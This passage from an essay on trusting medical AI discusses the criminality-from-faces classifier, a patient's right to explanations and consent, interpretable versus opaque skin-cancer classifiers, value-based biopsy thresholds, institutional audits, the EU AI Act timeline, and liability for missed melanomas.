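The interviews and experiments differ on how carefully people use the evidence. In interviews, physicians say they would ask how well researchers had validated a system and on whom. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues had no information about validation, and most followed the labels anyway. Doctors also say they want explanations when they disagree with a system, which is when a convincing but wrong explanation can do the most harm. When physicians who had the right answer disagreed with CORA, a citation that seemed to support CORA's answer usually changed their minds.

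Part of the conflict disappears once we separate adopting a system from acting on one of its outputs. Anthony Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, argues that explanations encourage clinicians to try a system, while evidence of reliability determines whether a hospital adopts it. The physicians in the heart failure interviews mostly discussed what would make a tool worth adopting, whereas most experiments measure what people do with a single piece of advice. A doctor might choose a classifier based on the best available trial and still accept a wrong label because the heat map looked convincing.

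Value-based trust therefore describes well how many doctors and patients think they should decide whether to trust AI. It matches their behavior best when the results are immediate and easy to compare with the advice. When results are slow or hard to interpret, trust seems to depend more on the system's label, a convincing citation or the most recent mistake.

Someone else could track the results for them. Ahn and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that people's trust responds to the accuracy figures they are told as well as to the accuracy they observe. The clinic could give the dermatologist a monthly count of the melanomas that the classifier missed among the moles sent to the laboratory, so that she would not have to judge the classifier by the few mistakes she happened to remember.

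## What accuracy leaves out: reasons, consent and responsibility

A monthly count of missed melanomas can help the dermatologist judge how far to believe the skin classifier's labels. Some critics think it could be morally wrong for her to act on them even if the classifier misses very few melanomas. They think doctors owe patients reasons for a diagnosis and a real choice about treatment, and that a good record provides neither.

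### A classifier for criminals

Durán and Pozzi use Wu and Zhang's network for identifying "criminals" by their faces as an example of an accurate system that nobody should trust. Durán and Pozzi grant that the network is reliable, with a reported accuracy of 95%, but hold that a judge could not trust it, because imprisoning people for the shape of their noses would violate their rights and deny them a fair trial.

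The 95% is not quite right. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, give the network's accuracy as 89.5%, and 0.954 is its area under the curve. Neither figure shows how often the network would be right about a man in the street, because 39% of the men in the photographs were criminals. Wu and Zhang did that calculation themselves. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

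$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 4.4\%$$

About 22 of every 23 men the method flagged would be innocent. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of it.

Wu and Zhang also found facial features that distinguished the two groups. On average, the criminals' upper lips curved 23% more, and the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller. A judge who knew this would have no better reason to convict. If the court replaced the network with a simple rule about lip curvature, everyone could follow the reasoning, but the verdicts would be just as unjust, so the injustice does not come from the network's opacity.

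The data are a more serious problem. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that police forces and ministries supplied or published the criminals' photographs, while the other photographs came from the internet. The network could have used any consistent difference between the two sources to tell the groups apart. Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out by adding random noise to hide the traces of particular cameras, and the network still got 77% right. But noise would not hide a difference in social class or in how relaxed the men looked. Wu and Zhang admit that they could not control for class, and that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight".

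Bowyer and colleagues also doubt that there is a right answer for the network to learn. They imagine photographs of one person before he thinks of committing a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. Nothing about his face changes when he becomes a criminal. Whether an act is a crime can also depend on the state and the year.

Even if these problems disappeared and the network really could pick out men with convictions, it would be wrong for a judge to use it. A court tries people for particular acts, and the shape of a man's mouth is not evidence that he robbed a particular shop. He also could not challenge the result the way he could cross-examine a witness. The main fault is therefore in using the network to decide guilt. Defenders of value-based trust can accept this, because they judge results by their worth for a purpose, and these results are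 worthless for deciding guilt. The skin classifier is different because a melanoma affects how a mole looks, and the patient came to the clinic to find out about that mole.

### Explaining a diagnosis to the patient

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) argues that using unexplained AI is wrong even for a purpose as good as medical care. Doctors have a duty to give care that is effective and respects patients' dignity and autonomy, and Chan thinks this requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A doctor who takes either from a black box cannot explain it, so hospitals that adopt black boxes give up some care in return for computing power.

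Chan's reasons are mostly practical. Some patients refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis because they know too little about it, and a doctor who can explain how she reached it may persuade them to start treatment. Chemotherapy has miserable side effects, and patients are more likely to continue with it if the doctor can explain why it is the right treatment for them. Other patients want to ask questions and get informative answers, and answering them is part of treating them with respect.

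Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot" if they can confirm its suggestions independently, as a writer checks a spellchecker's corrections before accepting them. They may also use one for desperately ill patients who have little to lose, if the patients consent.

The co-pilot exception covers much of what the skin classifier does. If it labels a mole "malignant", the dermatologist sends a sample to the laboratory, and a pathologist can explain the diagnosis from the cells under the microscope, so nobody needs an explanation from the classifier. The hard case is a mole that looks harmless to the dermatologist but that the classifier labels "malignant" for no reason she can find. Chan thinks the dermatologist may still advise the patient according to her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient decide. If the classifier is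 right more often than she is, some patients will die because she followed her own judgement. Chan cites an estimate that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths in the United States, which suggests that greater accuracy might save many lives.

Chan also answers London's point about lithium, arguing that a psychiatrist who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient led her to do so and can check whether the trials included people like him. With a black box, she would not know which facts affected the output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply that she can compare the patient with the people in the training data in the same way. That would help her decide whether to rely on the system, but it would not help a patient who asks which facts about him led to the diagnosis.

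Blackman and Veerapen add that patients often go without explanations even when no AI is involved. Doctors call many illnesses "idiopathic", meaning the cause is unknown, and by one estimate up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who doesn't know what caused a disease can usually still explain why she thinks the patient has it. Chan is right that patients lose something when their doctor can't explain a diagnosis. But a patient who understood the choice might well accept that loss to avoid a missed cancer, so it matters what doctors tell patients before asking them to choose.

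### What patients need to know before they consent

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before treatment, but it is not obvious that patients can give it when nobody can explain the diagnosis. The philosopher Sam Director thinks they can. *Can AI Be Your Doctor* (University of Richmond, 2025) summarises Director's distinction between two kinds of consent. *First-order consent* requires information about the reasoning behind the diagnosis and recommended treatment, while *higher-order consent* requires information about the AI system's reliability. Director argues that higher-order consent is compatible with black-box AI and morally worthwhile in its own right.

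A case in *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) supports Director. A friend of one author had finished gruelling chemotherapy, and her cancer was gone. Her doctors then told her that an AI system predicted a much lower risk of recurrence with another round, and pressed her to have it. They could not say how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable on, which factors it had considered or when anyone had last evaluated it. Of these, only the factors are first-order information. The doctors could have found out the rest without looking inside the system, and it would have helped her judge how seriously to take the prediction. She was also considering how miserable more chemotherapy would be, which her doctors seem to have given little weight.

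For higher-order consent, a doctor has to tell the patient how likely she is to have cancer if the classifier returns a "malignant" label, and say if the tests included few people like her. A patient who hears only that the classifier is "90% accurate" may badly misjudge that likelihood.

Consent also cannot make up for missing evidence. In their editorial *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that if a doctor has good reason to think a tool is faulty, asking the patient to agree to it does not make using it acceptable. A health system needs sufficient evidence that a tool works before offering it to anyone. London, the philosopher who compared black boxes with lithium, puts testing first in both arguments.

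The law requires less than Director does. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025), consent law in many jurisdictions, including the United States, does not explicitly require doctors to disclose that they used AI. American doctors must still disclose anything material to a reasonable patient's decision. But *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) notes that doctors seldom mention other decision aids, such as software that reads heart traces, even though these affect treatment. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the duty might extend further when a system is more opaque or plays an outsized role in the decision, or when a hospital uses it to save money. On that view, a clinic that sends people home because of a "benign" label would have to disclose more than one that uses the labels to sort its photographs.

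### Systems that doctors can understand

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by buying an *interpretable* system, one simple enough for people to see how it reaches its outputs. London objects that such systems are often less accurate, and calls a blanket preference for them "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring patients some other benefit.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal. An accurate output helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may not act on outputs they don't understand. People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, as the participants in the speed-dating experiments did. Experts and people who think the algorithm is opaque are especially prone to this.

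The less accurate system could save more lives if dermatologists act on its warnings more often. To use invented figures, suppose that for every 100 melanomas dermatologists would miss on their own, an opaque classifier detects 96 and an interpretable one detects 92. If the dermatologists act on 80% of the opaque classifier's warnings and 90% of the interpretable one's, they catch about 77 melanomas with the first and 83 with the second.

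With other figures, the opaque classifier would do better. In the experiments on explanations, people often followed correct advice only slightly more when it came with an explanation, and they also accepted wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues are therefore right that accuracy in a test is not the same as benefit to patients, but they have not shown that interpretable systems benefit patients more. A hospital could find out by giving its doctors each system in turn and comparing patient outcomes. Someone who trusts on the basis of value should welcome this comparison because it judges the systems by their results. Patients may favour accuracy, since Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to prioritise interpretability in healthcare than in other areas.

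There may not always be a choice to make. Hatherley and colleagues report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that the trade-off is largely a myth, at least for data with meaningful categories, such as blood pressure or age. Blackman and Veerapen answer with a mathematical argument. If $A$ is the set of all possible algorithms for a task and $E$ is the subset that people can explain, then

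$$\max_{a \in E} \text{performance}(a) \le \max_{a \in A} \text{performance}(a)$$

because the best algorithm in a subset cannot beat the best one in the whole set. This is true, but developers never search the whole set. They build one model, look at its mistakes and build another. Rudin's point is that they find the mistakes sooner in a model they can read, so they may end up with a better one. For photographs of moles it is less clear that a readable model could keep up, though Rudin cites some successes with images.

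Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, give a different reason for wanting transparency: doctors can learn from it. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent AI system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, discovers that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the system were a black box, she would have to either keep to her own judgement, knowing that the system is right more often than she is, or defer to it without knowing what was wrong with her judgement.

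Lim and colleagues think the doctor would lose some of her integrity by deferring, because she would be acting on a conclusion that isn't her own. This seems overstated. A dermatologist who accepts a pathologist's report over her first impression has not betrayed her convictions, because she believes that pathologists usually judge cells correctly.

Their point about learning is better. An accuracy test counts only the right answers on today's cases, so it misses what doctors learn for later ones. For example, researchers who studied an AI system's predictions for cardiac arrest patients noticed that creatinine, a waste product measured in blood, was associated with how some of the patients fared, and they developed a new score that included it. Doctors who always defer to a system may also lose the skill to notice when it goes wrong.

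But doctors can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a system that recommends palliative care for a patient called Hal, partly because he plays badminton. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton might be a sign of an active life, and that the explanation could prompt a useful talk about how Hal wants to live. But the link between badminton and the recommendation might equally be an accident of the training data, and a doctor could not tell which from the explanation alone.

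Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of transparency are not decisive and that hospitals have to weigh them against accuracy. They also think transparency may be worth less in emergencies, where nobody has time to study an explanation. For children in cardiac arrest, each extra minute before an ambulance crew arrives cuts the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

This trade-off also raises a question of fairness. Suppose a clinic chooses a transparent classifier that misses two more melanomas a year than an opaque one. Its dermatologists might learn enough from the transparent classifier to save more than two patients later on, but the harm would fall on the two whose melanomas it missed this year. A clinic could often avoid this by acting on the opaque system's labels while its doctors study the transparent one.

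### Who decides what a result is worth

Setting a classifier's threshold depends on values, as does choosing between classifiers. A classifier that outputs only "malignant" or "benign" has a built-in threshold, the estimated chance of melanoma above which it outputs "malignant". A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers but more needless biopsies.

Suppose a patient thinks that missing a melanoma would be $k$ times as bad as having a needless biopsy. If the chance of melanoma is $p$, the expected harm of leaving the mole alone is $p \times k$, and the expected harm of a biopsy is $1 - p$. A biopsy is then worthwhile when

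$$p > \frac{1}{k + 1}$$

A patient who has already had one melanoma might put $k$ at 200, and should then want a biopsy if the chance of melanoma is above 0.5%. Someone who scars badly might put it at 20, and should want one only if the chance is above about 4.8%. If the classifier gives both patients the same 2% chance, the first is right to have a biopsy and the second is right to decline one.

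Theunissen and Browning, drawing on the philosopher Biddle, warn that if medical professionals set such thresholds alone, they may act paternalistically and overtreat patients. Systems that recommend treatments raise the same problem. Chan cites McDougall's worry that a system might rank longer life above less suffering without the patient knowing.

The clinic could reduce the problem by showing patients the estimated chance instead of a label. The estimates would have to be *calibrated*, which means that about 2% of the moles given a 2% chance turn out to be melanomas. Researchers can check this from results, without understanding the network. But patients can't each have their own threshold if there are too few laboratories, because one person's biopsy delays another's. A public health service then has to set a common threshold, and it should publish the threshold and the reasons for it.

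A manufacturer that sets the threshold to maximize overall accuracy in effect treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a needless biopsy, a judgment that hardly any patient would accept.

### Checking results on a patient's behalf

A patient weighing a scar against a 2% risk can't check that the risk is really 2%. Theunissen and Browning think doctors, and through them patients, need what they call an *institutional explanation*, an account of why people should rely on a system in a particular setting. It need not explain any single output. It covers which patients' data the developers trained the system on, what they were trying to achieve, how they worked with the doctors who would use it, and when the next audit is due.

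Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients accept a consent form that lists the risks of surgery because they already trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons, so the form is not the source of their trust. Theunissen and Browning think accuracy scores and heat maps likewise reassure only people who already have grounds to trust the institution that supplies them.

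One of their examples is a network that predicted that people with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors thought this absurd and ignored the system. London points out that the prediction was correct, because hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively. A list of the most important factors would only have shown them "asthma", which was what puzzled them in the first place. They needed to know that the predictions depended on patients getting their usual care. Without that information, a doctor who believed the prediction might have sent an asthmatic patient home.

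Other failures appear only in use. Google built a system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy in the laboratory, where the photographs were sharp and well lit. Clinics often took blurred or badly lit photographs that the system could not read, and using it became a burden to the nurses. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure blood oxygen, often read too high for people with darker skin. Doctors had used them for years before a study in 2020 drew attention to the size of the error. Theunissen and Browning therefore want institutions to commit to regular audits and to say in advance where they are unsure.

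The weakness of an institutional explanation is that the institution usually has something to sell. Epic, for example, could have given hospitals a persuasive account of how carefully it built its sepsis model. Patients need regulators to ensure that the people checking a model include some who gain nothing from a favourable answer.

The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on "high-risk" systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties, the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices, the law firm CMS gives the date as 2 August 2028. A skin classifier sold as a medical device would belong to the second group, so for now it has to meet only the existing rules for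 devices.

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties for stand-alone systems as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a formal conformity assessment. For medical devices, companies will combine this assessment with the one that device law already requires. Developers can fulfil most of these duties for a network they don't understand. Human oversight is harder, because an overseer who is given only the network's label may not know when to overrule it.

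Hospitals also have to decide for themselves which AI systems to use. *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) proposes a step-by-step procedure for introducing black-box systems, partly because interpretable versions of large language models may be impossible. The procedure sorts systems by risk and requires more oversight of the riskier ones.

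### Who answers for a missed melanoma

Many doctors worry that they will be blamed for an opaque system's mistakes. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 papers and found no agreement on whether medical AI must be explainable, say that a doctor can't show that it was reasonable to follow a wrong output, or explain what she thought was wrong with a right output she rejected.

They answer that we should ask whether the doctor decided with reasonable care, given everything she knew, and that a careful decision can still turn out badly. Doctors already use clinical guidelines in this way, although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. A dermatologist acts reasonably if she follows a classifier's "benign" label after examining an ordinary-looking mole, but not if the mole is bleeding and growing, however good the classifier's record is.

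This answer assumes that a doctor looks at the mole. If the clinic sends people home on the label alone, no doctor has made a decision that they could defend. Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments from fairness and fundamental rights convincing against black boxes that make decisions by themselves. A clinic that uses one anyway should answer for that policy, since it chose to remove the doctor from the decision.

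The clinic is also at fault if it bought new cameras and never retested the classifier, and the manufacturer is at fault if it knew that an update missed melanomas on the scalp and did not disclose it. A paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that expert witnesses would need records of how developers trained and tested the system more than a technical explanation of the output. That fits Bryson's proposals on record-keeping and liability, as well as Sutrop's and Nickel's view that the obligations lie with the people behind the machine.

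Sometimes a classifier will miss a patient's melanoma even though everyone did their job. The classifier was well tested, the clinic published its miss rate, and hers was one of the few misses expected at that rate. Blaming someone would be unfair, but it would also be unfair to leave her uncompensated, because the clinic accepted a certain number of misses to spare other patients needless biopsies. There is a good case for compensating her without requiring her to prove negligence, since she would otherwise have to show what went wrong inside a network that its own makers cannot explain.
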